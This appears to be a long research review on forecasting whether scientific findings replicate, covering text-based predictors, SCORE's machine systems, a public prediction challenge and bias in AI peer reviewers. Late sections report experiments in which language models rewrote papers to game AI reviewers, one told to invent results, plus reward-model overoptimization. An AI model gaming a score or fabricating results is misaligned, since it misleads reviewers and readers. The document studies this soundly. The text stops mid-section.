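LIWC also has summary scores for some of the traits the team describes, but they give that description little support. The team describes the text of replicable studies as complex and analytical, yet the score for analytical thinking leaned towards failed replication (−0.18, standard error 0.16). The coefficients were +0.07 for authenticity and +0.03 for an obfuscation index that other researchers had linked to fraudulent papers.

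The text may still carry signal, because a model can improve its forecasts by combining many associations that are each too weak to pass a test alone. In that case, the evidence supports the claim that wording helps predict replication, but not any particular account of what good or bad writing looks like.

### The authors' doubts and three other explanations

Like Uzzi, Herzenstein and colleagues propose that authors' intuition about whether a finding is true affects their choice of words. In support, they point out that the focal study's text predicts replicability better than the full paper's text does. A paper often contains several studies, and its authors may trust some more than others.

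The explanation is hard to test because it can fit opposite results. Nonreplicable studies used certainty words less often, which the team interprets as honest doubt, and positive words more often, which it interprets as an effort to persuade. More frequent certainty words could also have been interpreted as persuasion. Testing the idea properly would require asking authors how confident they are while they write and checking whether their answers account for the link between wording and replication.

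Research topic could also explain the word-list results, even though keywords were among the controls. For the word lists, the team had to reduce the keywords from 43 to 19 and merged any topic with fewer than two successes or fewer than two failures. One such topic was embodiment, the study of how bodily sensations affect judgment. The summary statistics imply that 10 of 11 embodiment studies failed to replicate. The touch-and-feeling list includes "hand", "weight", "cold", "press" and "warmth", which are words an embodiment experiment needs. The negative coefficient for that list may therefore reflect only the poor replication record of embodiment research rather than writing style. The anxiety list, with "aversion", "fear" and "avoidance", also looks more like a list of research subjects than a style.

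Journal style is another possible explanation. The team controlled for discipline and year but not for journal, although Mottelson and Kontogiorgos had already warned that journals' restrictions and habits could affect text-based scores. Semicolons, which have the largest coefficient in the table, are a plausible example. Journals have different rules on punctuation and on how to separate a string of statistics, and it is hard to see why doubt would make authors use more semicolons. The team left punctuation out of its main tables. Its explanation for the weak results from abstracts also assumes that journals' rules affect authors' wording, and some journals have rules for the rest of the paper too.

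The random splits can't rule this out, because they put papers from the same journal in both the training and the test set. Holding out whole journals would be a better test.

A third possibility is that the words describe how strong the results were. The controls include the p-value and effect size of only the result that replicators tested, while the text covers everything the researchers found. Researchers can write that "all" the measures showed an effect, or that it held in "each" condition, only if the results were that consistent. Quantifiers and certainty words would then predict replication because the evidence was more consistent. This would also explain why the text of the focal study, which describes the relevant evidence, predicts replication better than the text of the full paper.

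In that case, the wording is a reliable cue only in papers whose authors describe their results accurately, because an author can write "all" and "each" more often without collecting more data.

### Studies from the same article

To hold authors, topic and journal constant, Herzenstein and colleagues compared studies within the same article. Six articles in their data had at least one study that replicated and at least one that failed. For each of 62 text features, they calculated the average difference between the successes and the failures as Cohen's d (the difference divided by a standard deviation). The absolute value of d was above 0.3 for 26 features, and the team concludes that writing styles differ substantially between studies in the same article. They describe 0.3 as a medium effect, although Cohen's usual benchmark for medium is 0.5.

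With six articles, many features would exceed 0.3 by luck. How many depends on the standard deviation in the formula. If the team had used the standard deviation of the six differences, as researchers often do with paired data, about half of all features would pass when none had any connection to replication. The supplement shows that it used the standard deviation across all 299 studies. The number expected by chance then depends on how similar two studies in the same article usually are:

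| Correlation between two studies in one article | Features above 0.3 by chance, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 36 |
| 0.5 | about 27 |
| 0.8 | about 13 |

These figures assume that the features are normally distributed, and they account for the articles that had three or four studies. The team doesn't report the correlation, but a value around 0.5 would be unsurprising because the same people write both studies, usually about similar experiments. At that value, chance would produce almost exactly the 26 that the team found, so the count is not evidence that authors write differently about studies that will fail.

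The direction of the differences is somewhat better evidence. Of the 26 features, 20 differed in the same direction as in the main analysis, compared with about 13 expected by chance. But the features are not independent. "Were" counts as an auxiliary verb, a common verb and a past-tense word, so one article with an unusual number of "were"s can shift three features at once. The six articles are also part of the data that produced the main results, so some agreement was likely anyway.

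Of the eight categories that were significant in the main analysis, only positive emotion differed by more than 0.3 in the expected direction (0.33). Quantifiers, prepositions and the abstraction index also differed in the expected direction, but by less than 0.15, and anxiety words showed practically no difference. Certainty words were more common in the studies that failed to replicate, with a difference of 0.50. Touch-and-feeling words also reversed, with a difference of 0.84, which is compatible with their coefficient having reflected the topic. Six articles are too few to overturn or confirm the main results.

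Comparing studies within an article also doesn't remove the effect of stronger results. The successful studies in these six articles had an average p-value of 0.014 and an average effect size of r = 0.37, while the failures averaged 0.056 and r = 0.27. The authors could see these numbers when they wrote, so if they did describe the weaker studies differently, they may have been responding to the p-value and not to a private hunch.

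### Why an earlier study found nothing

Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, reported no evidence that their text model was biased by persuasion words or by novelty words such as "remarkable". This result is compatible with the finding that positive language goes with failure to replicate, although the two seem to conflict.

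Yang and colleagues examined what their model's predictions depended on, while Herzenstein and colleagues examined which words accompanied real replication outcomes. The two studies' word lists also differ, since "remarkable" and "unexpected" are used to promote a finding, whereas "greater" and "value" are mostly used to describe one.

The passages analyzed also differ. Yang and colleagues used the prose of the paper. Herzenstein and colleagues found no reliable effect of positive words in the full text either (−0.20, standard error 0.18), and their significant result comes only from the text of the focal study.

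Sample size could also explain the difference. A coefficient of −0.43 corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.2 with the outcome, which is too weak to detect reliably in the 96 papers Yang and colleagues used for training. Neither result establishes whether hype is harmless or a warning sign.

### Measuring overstatement directly

Newer research measures promotional language more carefully than a general-purpose word list can. *Hype or not?* (2025) sets out to formalize the automatic detection of hype in biomedical papers, with the aim of reducing it. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) uses large language models to extract promotional language from papers' introductions and compares its intensity with how strongly reviewers endorsed the work. Reviewers' endorsement is a different outcome from replication, though.

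A more useful approach is to compare a claim with the evidence for it. A word count can't distinguish "our results prove" after one small experiment, where it is an exaggeration, from the same phrase after a mathematical proof, where it may be fair. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and had language models find the passages, tables and figures in each paper that supported them. The models then scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then with its peer reviews as well. Adding the reviews raised the scores by 0.028 on average.

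Two researchers with PhD-level expertise rated 30 of the claims. Their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then trained smaller models to reproduce the automated scores, and the best model's output had a correlation of 0.65 with them. As a demonstration, the team reworded a claim from one paper while leaving the evidence unchanged. A version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and one with "we formally prove" scored 0.85.

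This score measures overclaiming much better than any LIWC category does, but James and colleagues had no replication outcomes, and they present it as a check on how well a claim matches its evidence, not on whether the claim is correct. A finding can easily have a low overstatement score and still fail to replicate. For example, a psychologist might run a small experiment, get p = 0.04 and write that the result is preliminary and may not hold in other groups. That claim matches the evidence and would deserve a low score, but the finding will more likely than not fail in a replication of the same size. Conversely, a psychologist who gets p = 0.000001 with thousands of participants and announces a revolution in the study of memory has overstated the result, but the effect will almost certainly replicate.

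To find out whether overstatement predicts replication, researchers would have to score the overstatement in papers with known replication outcomes, such as the 299 studies that Herzenstein and colleagues collected, and check whether the score improves predictions based on the original p-value alone.

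## Forecasts tested against new replications

Most accuracy figures for models built on coded features or text come from cross-validation within a few completed replication projects. Altmejd and colleagues also registered forecasts for 21 new experiments, and their model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. But most of those 21 were the kind of social science experiment the model had been trained on. SCORE and the public competition that followed it tested predictors on a much wider range of claims, including some from fields such as criminology and public administration that earlier projects had hardly covered.

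### SCORE's three machine systems

SCORE funded three teams to build automated predictors. One of them, Synthetic Markets, led by Sarah Rajtmajer at Pennsylvania State University, simulates a prediction market for each paper. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* describes an early version, in which a contract that pays out if the paper replicates starts at a price of 0.50. Each simulated trader covers a region of the space defined by 41 features of the paper and buys only if the paper falls inside that region. Purchases move the price, and the final price is the forecast. The team trained the market over 50 generations by running it on papers with known outcomes, deleting the traders that lost money, and adding slightly altered copies of the profitable ones. Because the features describe the whole paper, this version could not give two claims in the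 same paper different scores.

Jay Pujara's team at the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE around a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Cohen reports in *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science* that the graph drew on over 250 million academic papers. The team used authorship and references as links and attached details such as sample sizes and effect sizes to the papers. A paper's score could therefore depend on who wrote it and what it cited as well as on its evidence. MACRO-SCORE's *Scoring Scientific Research* also lists social media among the planned inputs. Pujara told Cohen that combining the text and the network worked much better than either alone, and called the result "state-of-the-art performance on predicting reproducibility".

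Two Six Technologies developed the third system, A+, under James Gentile. He had also worked on the 2021 system by Gelman and colleagues, which analyzes each study in a paper separately. That system's early forecasts used little more than a p-value and had an AUC of 0.89 on 11 test cases.

Rajtmajer and colleagues report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (2026) that none of the three systems could distinguish the SCORE claims that replicated from those that didn't. The early results had given weak grounds for expecting better, since one came from 11 cases and another covered only the 68 of 192 papers on which the simulated traders bet. The Center for Open Science takes the failure as a reason for caution about earlier successes with machine methods.

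The teams had designed all three systems to predict human experts' judgments of claims, because SCORE had thousands of those judgments and few replication outcomes. This adds a second source of error, since experts forecast replication imperfectly and the machine predicts their forecasts imperfectly. If the experts' forecasts have an AUC of 0.76, their correlation with the outcomes is about 0.45. A machine whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those forecasts, and contain no other useful information, would then have a correlation of only about 0.22 with the outcomes and an AUC of about 0.63. On a few dozen replications, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. A machine trained this way also learns the cues that experts respond to, whether or not those cues predict replication.

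*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the signal. It reports correlations between replication outcomes and SCORE's human and machine predictions, with a median of 0.23 and a range from −0.10 to 0.47. These correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.63, 0.44 and 0.77. The human forecasts had AUCs near the top of that range, so the machine forecasts probably account for much of the lower part.

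Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, said in The New York Times (2026) that the AI is "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate before it could be used on its own.

### What human forecasters achieved

Two other SCORE teams collected human forecasts for a set of 3,000 papers. Replication Markets ran prediction markets and surveys with rewards for accuracy. The repliCATS project had small groups estimate a claim's chance of replicating, discuss it and estimate again, then combined their estimates mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications.

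| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Median accuracy (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods on their best metrics. These figures match the upper ends of the two accuracy ranges, although the Center seems to have swapped the methods. With 37 replications, 76% is 28 correct forecasts and 78% is 29, a difference of one study.

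The medians are a fairer summary, because nobody could have known in advance which of the 38 ways of combining the group's answers in the project's data set, *repliCATS-SCORE*, would do best. Picking the most accurate one after seeing the outcomes makes a method look better than it is. Even the medians are imprecise, since an AUC of 0.76 on 37 studies is compatible with a true value from about 0.60 to 0.92. The New York Times reports a similar accuracy, about three-quarters, but for 132 replications, which would make the result considerably more certain.

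If the human result holds, SCORE's replication outcomes were partly predictable from the papers and experts' knowledge of the field, so chance in the replications alone can't explain the machines' failure.

### Three rounds of public competition

The Center for Open Science's Predicting Replicability Challenge was open to any team and any automated method. Teams started with about 300 outcomes that the Center had selected from the FORRT database of replications. For the new claims, the organizers sometimes gave teams more exact p-values than the papers did. One published example is the claim that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. The paper reports only "p < .05", but the organizers recalculated the p-value from the test statistic and gave teams 0.006.

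Unlike Wu and colleagues' software, the teams did not have to find the relevant p-value among dozens of others, so a model could have started from the p-value alone. Vu and Faridani's formula, which uses little more than the p-value, had a Brier score of 0.216 on 70 earlier replications. It would have been a more demanding baseline than the constant 0.5 that the Center used.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
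|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams whose best model beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replicated in the top fifth of scores | – | 78% | 61% |
| Replicated in the bottom fifth | – | 33% | 29% |
| Gap between the two | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |
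| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | – |

In the first round, ten teams sent the Center for Open Science 30 sets of scores. Every team did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33, but worse than answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25. In the second round, every team beat 0.25. These comparisons count only the best of up to three sets from each team, but this explains little of the improvement, since Center for Open Science researchers found that nearly all the individual models beat 0.25 too.

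The last round used claims about health behavior. Only 8 of the 15 teams beat the baseline, and several had relatively poor scores.

### Resolution and calibration

A Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus calibration error. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall replication rate, so it is highest when half of the claims replicate. The Center for Open Science calculated uncertainties of 0.249, 0.247 and 0.249 for the three rounds, so differences in uncertainty can't explain the different results.

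Resolution measures how much replication rates differ between claims with high scores and claims with low ones. In the first round, claims in the top fifth of scores replicated only four percentage points more often than claims in the bottom fifth, so a laboratory looking for doubtful claims would have gained little by picking the lowest scores. In the second round, the gap was 45 points, and two-thirds of the lowest-scoring claims failed to replicate.

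Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual replication rates, and it can be large even when a model ranks claims well. If a model gives 0.95 to every claim in the top fifth and 78% of them replicate, the miscalibration adds about 0.03 to the average Brier score for those claims. In Round 2, claims with forecasts below 0.3 replicated more often than predicted, and those above 0.9 replicated less often, which are both signs of overconfidence. Forecasts between 0.3 and 0.9 were close to the actual rates.

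The gaps between the top and bottom fifths can also be used to estimate the lowest Brier scores possible with perfect calibration. If the replication rate rises in equal steps from the bottom fifth to the top, the resolution is one-eighth of the squared gap, and the best scores are 0.249 for Round 1, 0.222 for Round 2 and 0.236 for Round 3. After the second round, the Center for Open Science said automated prediction could become a viable way to evaluate research if scores were consistently below 0.20. Under the same assumption, such scores would require a gap of more than 60 percentage points, for example 82% in the top fifth and 18% in the bottom.

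The third round's weaker scores seem to have come from both components. The gap shrank, and the highest forecasts were well above the actual replication rates. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had learned to expect the earlier rounds' replication rates, while the new claims replicated about ten points less often. If every forecast is ten points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.01, from the best possible 0.236 to 0.246, which is still slightly below the baseline. The teams with clearly worse scores must therefore have made other mistakes, most likely forecasts that were too extreme.

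Chance also had more influence in the last round. A well-calibrated model that gives every claim a forecast of either 0.34 or 0.66 has an expected Brier score of about 0.225. It would beat 0.25 on 97% of random sets of 130 claims but on only 88% of sets of 41. Since all the teams scored the same 41 claims, a few surprising outcomes could have worsened many teams' scores at once. The lower replication rate could also be due to chance, because a rate of 46% among 41 claims is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 62%.

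### Why the second round went better

Before Round 2, the Center released the outcomes of the 132 claims from Round 1 as training data, which may explain the improvement. The earlier replication projects had mostly repeated psychology and economics experiments, whereas SCORE also covered many other fields and included studies based on surveys and government statistics. With the new outcomes, models could learn what distinguished successful replications from failed ones in this mixture.

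The similarity of the new training outcomes to the test claims probably did more than their number to raise the median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66. The training data grew from about 300 outcomes to a little over 430, and adding that much data of the same kind would seldom raise AUC so far. Experience with the competition can't be the whole reason, because seven of the 15 teams in Round 2 were new and all seven beat the baseline at their first attempt. Better calibration can't account for the rise, because AUC depends only on the ranking of the predictions.

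The models may have learned how cues such as sample size work in the fields that SCORE covers, but they may also have learned about individual papers. SCORE's replications covered 274 claims from only 164 papers, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, and the first two rounds of the competition together used 262 SCORE claims. If the organizers put some claims from a paper in Round 1 and others in Round 2, a model could have used the outcomes of the first claims to predict the others. Two claims from one paper share authors, a topic and often data, so the outcome of one is a good clue to the outcome of the other, but it doesn't help predict whether claims from a new paper will replicate.

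Other things changed between the rounds. Teams had more time, new teams may have been better, and the claims were different. For a single model, the difference between two AUCs, each measured on about 130 claims, has a standard error of 0.07, so a rise of 0.13 is not far outside what chance could produce.

Round 3 comes closest to testing whether the cues carry over to new replications, because its claims came from a different replication project, but its results are compatible with anything from full carryover to none. The gap between the top and bottom fifths of claims fell from 45 to 32 points. A model that had learned only the peculiarities of SCORE should have lost its ability to separate successes from failures, so the remaining gap suggests that the models had also learned something more general. However, a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight, and for one model a gap of 32 points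 has a margin of error of about 46 points in either direction. Pooling 15 teams makes the figure only somewhat more reliable, since they all scored the same claims.

Teams that still have their models could easily test this directly by retraining them without the 132 outcomes and scoring the Round 2 claims again. They could then repeat the test, leaving out 132 outcomes from another project instead. They could also remove every training claim whose paper appears in the test set, to rule out leakage between claims from the same paper.

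The competition's results don't show which cues the models used. A good Brier score alone can't show whether a model relied on the strength of the evidence, the field or the wording of the claim, and the Center for Open Science's reports on the rounds compare only scores, without listing features or their importance. The Center mentions language models, AI agents and machine learning as possible approaches. The rules require teams to publish a description of their methods at the end of the competition, though they may keep their models private. In its report on Round 3, the Center promised a more thorough analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated predictions.

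### Markets trained mostly on psychology

Chakravorti and colleagues published enough detail to examine performance by field. They trained simulated traders on 402 outcomes, including 252 from psychology and 99 from economics. They then tested the market on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were not yet public. In the hybrid version, researchers from the relevant field traded alongside the simulated traders for 12 hours, with $25 for each claim. The team also ran human-only markets for three of the fields.

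The table gives mean absolute errors, on which always answering 0.5 scores 0.50.

| Field | Training outcomes | Test claims that replicated | Error, machines only | Error, hybrid | Error, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 252 | 2 of 5 | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 |
| Economics | 99 | 3 of 5 | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 |
| Marketing | 20 | 3 of 5 | 0.430 | 0.490 | – |
| Sociology | 8 | 3 of 5 | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 |
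| Political science | 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | – |
| Education | 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.458 | 0.488 | – |

Differences in the machine market's error between fields mostly reflect how many of each field's five claims happened to replicate. The machines priced all 30 claims between 0.61 and 0.76, with an average of 0.67. A market that priced every claim at 0.67 would have an error of 0.53 in a field where two of five claims replicated and 0.47 where three did. The actual errors are all within 0.04 of these values. The market did worst in psychology, where it should have done best if cues from psychology carried over poorly to other fields, but with differences this small, that result is almost no evidence about the cues.

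The order of the prices is more informative about what the machines had learned. Within each field, every claim that replicated can be paired with every claim that failed. In psychology and economics, the market gave the higher price to the claim that replicated in 9 of 12 pairs. In the other four fields, which together supplied 39 training outcomes, it did so in 12 of 24, the result expected from guessing. This difference would be expected if the cues work only in the fields they came from, but with ten claims in one group of fields and 20 in the other, it could easily be chance.

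Poor transfer is plausible because each trader in the market bids on papers that resemble a single training study. Six training outcomes came from political science, so most of the traders that bid on a political science paper must represent studies from other fields. In the 2021 version, traders did not bid when a paper was too unlike the training studies. For the hybrid markets, the team rejected settings that produced hardly any trading. The new market priced every paper, including those from fields with almost no training data, and its Brier score across the 30 claims works out to 0.249.

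Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets matched or outperformed the machines in most fields. The hybrid markets' average error was slightly lower, at 0.454 compared with 0.470. But they were on the right side of 0.5 for 16 of the 30 claims, whereas the machines, which predicted success every time, were right about 17. In psychology, adding the machines seems to have made the forecasts worse. The human traders alone were right about three of the five claims, and the hybrid market was right about one. For example, the psychologists' own market closed at 0.17 for a claim that later failed, but with machines in the market the price ended at 0.57.

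Human forecasters also had trouble with transfer, at least to sociology, where their error was larger than if they had given every claim a 50% chance of replicating. Much of that error came from one claim that replicated even though the sociologists had given it a 23% chance.

### When the field itself is the cue

A predictor can also learn that some fields replicate better than others, but this pattern may be the least likely to carry over. In the earlier replication projects, 61% of the economics experiments replicated, compared with 36% of the psychology findings. A model trained on both could therefore score economics papers higher. Abatayo and colleagues found that in SCORE, economics had the lowest estimated replication rate of any field, at 43%, and education the highest, at 63%.

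The reversal may not be real, because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 28% to 64% for economics and from 32% to 86% for education. The two projects also sampled different kinds of work. The older one repeated laboratory experiments from two leading journals, while SCORE drew on a broader range of economics papers, many of which analyze existing data. A label such as "economics" can therefore refer to careful laboratory experiments in the training data but to quite different research in the test data.

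## Experiments that change the text or optimize a learned score

The most direct way to test whether a predictor uses a cue is to change only that cue in a paper and compare the predictor's scores for the two versions. A correlation between the cue and the scores is weaker evidence, because papers that differ in one respect usually differ in many others.

*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), an analysis of 124,000 reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows how easily correlations mislead. Promotional words had no detectable effect (p = 0.27). Reviewers had seemed to penalize them, but 71.8% of the list of hype words was standard vocabulary. Numbers that reported results also made no detectable difference. Numbers in the abstract had seemed to help a paper (p = 0.0000005), but the search had counted digits in the names of AI models, such as GPT-4o. The researchers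 withdrew seven findings in all.

### No direct test for replicability

No published experiment seems to have edited a paper's wording, stated p-value, sample size, journal or author names and recorded how a replicability predictor's score changed. Yang, Wu and Uzzi came close when they added details such as the authors' gender to their model's training data and found that its predictions hardly changed. But they retrained the model with the extra information, so their result doesn't show how an already trained model responds to an edited paper.

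For the simplest predictors, the effect of an edit can be calculated from the formula, so no experiment is needed. On Vu and Faridani's curve for psychology, changing the reported p-value from 0.05 to 0.005 doubles the forecast from 0.22 to 0.44. Random forests and text classifiers have to be run on both versions of the text, which should be quick for anyone who has the trained model and a few hundred papers.

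Statistical cues are hard to edit one at a time because they depend on each other. A correlation of 0.4 among 40 participants gives p = 0.01. If a researcher changes only the 40 to 165, the three numbers are no longer consistent, and the predictor is scoring an impossible result. To make them consistent, the researcher can either lower the p-value to about 0.0000001 or lower the correlation to 0.2. The first edit makes the evidence much stronger and the second doesn't, so an experiment on sample size could give very different answers depending on which one the researcher chose.

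*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) has language models answer as simulated participants in 14 studies, which avoids relying on the original papers' wording. The researchers didn't edit any cues, but they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In one set of results, the simulated effect for one study was −0.13 (p = 0.003) at a low temperature and 0.03 (p = 0.46) at a higher one. This kind of predictor may be less sensitive to style, but its predictions can depend on a setting unrelated to the study.

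### Rewording papers for AI reviewers

The closest experiments use language models that review papers. These models rate overall quality instead of replicability, and most of the papers are about computer science, so the effects may differ in size for replicability predictors.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, picked 60 ICLR submissions at random. They gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI review of it, asked for a single rewrite, and had AI reviewers score the result. The average score rose by 0.45 points (p < 0.0001), and the papers became more similar to one another. Before the rewriting, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores.

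Baumann and colleagues describe the rewrites as cosmetic. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich object in *Review Arcade* (2026) that the instructions didn't enforce this and may have encouraged substantial revisions. The rewriting model could also read the review, so it could address specific complaints. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore reflect changes to the content.

In a more tightly controlled test, *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content, including the results. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94 on a ten-point scale, and scores increased with the share polished. The simulated conference accepted papers that scored 6 or more, so even this small increase could decide the outcome for a paper near the threshold.

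It would be a mistake for a replicability predictor to score a paper higher because its text was polished, since polishing doesn't change the true effect. A reviewer judging quality could reasonably give the higher score, because clear writing has some value.

Hatzel and colleagues had a language model repeatedly edit 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences, about a third of which had been rejected. In each of ten rounds, the model reviewed the paper and proposed an edit in response. It also checked each edit and blocked any that weren't on a permitted list. One set of instructions prohibited substantive changes, another neither prohibited nor encouraged them, and a third told the model to get the paper accepted by any means, which could include inventing results. The researchers report that gaming the reviews worked "in specific scenarios", where it raised the overall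 scores of 36% of the papers.

Most papers gained nothing, even though the setup favored the editor. Qwen3.6-35B was the reviewer, editor and checker, so every edit responded to the same model that would score it. An author who didn't know which model would review the paper might do worse. Part of the 36% could also be noise, because a language model can score an unchanged paper differently on a second reading.

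The scores in this experiment were a weak measure of quality. Hatzel and colleagues tested six language models as reviewers, and even with each model's best prompt, only two came closer to the human scores than a reviewer that gave every paper 2.5 on the five-point scale. The two models' average errors were 0.65 and 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the constant score. A higher score after editing is therefore little evidence of a better paper.

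### Changing the authors' names

Several replicability predictors use information about authors and their universities. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how such information affects AI reviewers. The researchers showed four language models 8,910 versions of 330 economics papers. Each paper appeared anonymously, under the names of famous economists, under random names and with different universities attached.

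GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher on a six-point scale when they carried the name of a leading male economist than when they were anonymous. That difference is about two-thirds of the standard deviation of its ratings, and larger than the gap between its ratings of papers from the 25 top-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. The names of leading female economists also raised ratings, but by less, and random names made no detectable difference. One of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't give higher ratings to papers with famous names, but all four gave higher ratings to papers attributed to MIT or Harvard.

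In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects with the same GPT model. They combined ten papers from *PNAS*, a multidisciplinary journal, with 40 invented authors and four universities, and collected 402,500 responses. Showing an author's identity reduced the rate of recommendations to reject, which averaged 6.7%, by 1.7 percentage points. The model gave papers attributed to less prestigious universities quality scores about 1% lower when acting as editor and 0.6% lower when acting as reviewer.

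Invented names helped here but not in the economics experiment, possibly because every author in Howell and colleagues' audit was also listed with a university, while the random authors in the economics papers were not. The large number of responses makes the estimates precise for these ten papers, but ten published papers from one journal can't represent research in general.

When Howell and colleagues first removed author names from the ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified the authors correctly for six, and the team had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this. A replicability predictor built on a language model could therefore respond to an author's reputation even if its input contains no author information. Its predictions might also reflect news of a failed replication in its training data.

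*Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that when a stronger and a weaker affiliation were attached to the same paper, the stronger one received the better rating for 64.5% to 94.2% of papers, depending on the model. These rates measure how often the stronger affiliation was favored, not by how much, so they can't be compared directly with a 1% change in score. A model that always adds a hundredth of a point for a famous university would favor it 100% of the time. The confidence intervals imply that the number of papers counted ranged from 21 for one model to over 200 for others, so the analysis probably left out papers that got the same rating with both affiliations.

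Human reviewers also respond to names, perhaps more strongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022), who sent a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher to 3,300 potential reviewers. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

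### Giving people the strength of the evidence

One experiment varied the information given to forecasters of replication, using people rather than machines. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to judge whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time. When the researchers also told participants how strong the original evidence was, accuracy rose to 67%, or about two more correct forecasts out of 27.

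Because the researchers controlled who received the information, this is stronger evidence that a judge's forecasts depend on the statistics than a correlation would be. It also suggests that people can predict replicability to some extent from plausibility alone. But the participants received accurate information, so the experiment shows that an honest statement of the evidence helps, not how badly an inflated one would mislead.

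Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a comparable test on a language model, Gemma, by varying how much of each paper it was given. With 1% of the text or less, its ratings averaged about 3 on the six-point scale and hardly depended on the rank of the journal that had published the paper. With half or all of the text, the average was 3.5 to 4.0, and papers from higher-ranked journals scored better. Gemma's ratings therefore depended on more than an opening sentence or two, though the test can't separate the effect of the evidence in the rest of the paper from the effect of its style.

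### When training pushes a score upwards

A single edit to a paper can show whether its score changes. Training an AI system to raise the score is a stronger test because it can expose weaknesses experimenters didn't think to look for.

The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers so that developers can train a chatbot without asking people each time. Gao and colleagues wanted to compare these scores with true quality throughout training, but that would have required an enormous number of human judgments. Instead, they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones.

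They did this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and separately by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

Simple curves fit the true score well. If d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model, the gain in true score is:

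keeping the best of n answers: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly the true score improves at first, and β measures how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared, although the small model's score is higher than ever.

Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The largest collection of replications has only a little over 1,000 coded outcomes, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because a choice between two answers contains different information from a replication outcome.

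Nobody has measured such a curve for a replicability predictor. Doing so would require real replications of an agent's studies at several stages of training. A small calculation shows one way the score could rise without any change in the chance that a study replicates. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of the same study, with scores that average 0.45 and have a standard deviation of 0.05, and submits the version with the highest score. The best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so its expected score is 0.58. With 10,000 versions, it would be 0.64.

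Choosing among 100 different studies does less harm. If a predictor is well calibrated on studies like these, about 70% of those with a score of 0.7 will replicate, even if the agent discards every study with a lower score. Yekutieli's college and school differ in the same way, since the college discards weak students while the school discards only bad exam results. A predictor's score can be a fair guide to replicability when an agent uses it to choose which finding to pursue, but a poor one when the agent uses it to choose how to describe the finding.

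### Research agents and AI reviewers

Li and colleagues simulated a publication system in which a research agent wrote papers and AI reviewers scored them. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea and designed experiments, but running them would have cost too much, so it predicted the results instead. To compare its papers fairly with human ones, the team paired them by topic and didn't let the invented improvements exceed the real ones.

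The AI reviewers preferred the papers with invented results. The table's first column gives the average advantage of the agent's papers over the 100 human papers, on a ten-point scale. The next two columns give the change after a first revision guided by AI reviews. The last column compares papers about the limitations or risks of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and received the same scores from human reviewers.

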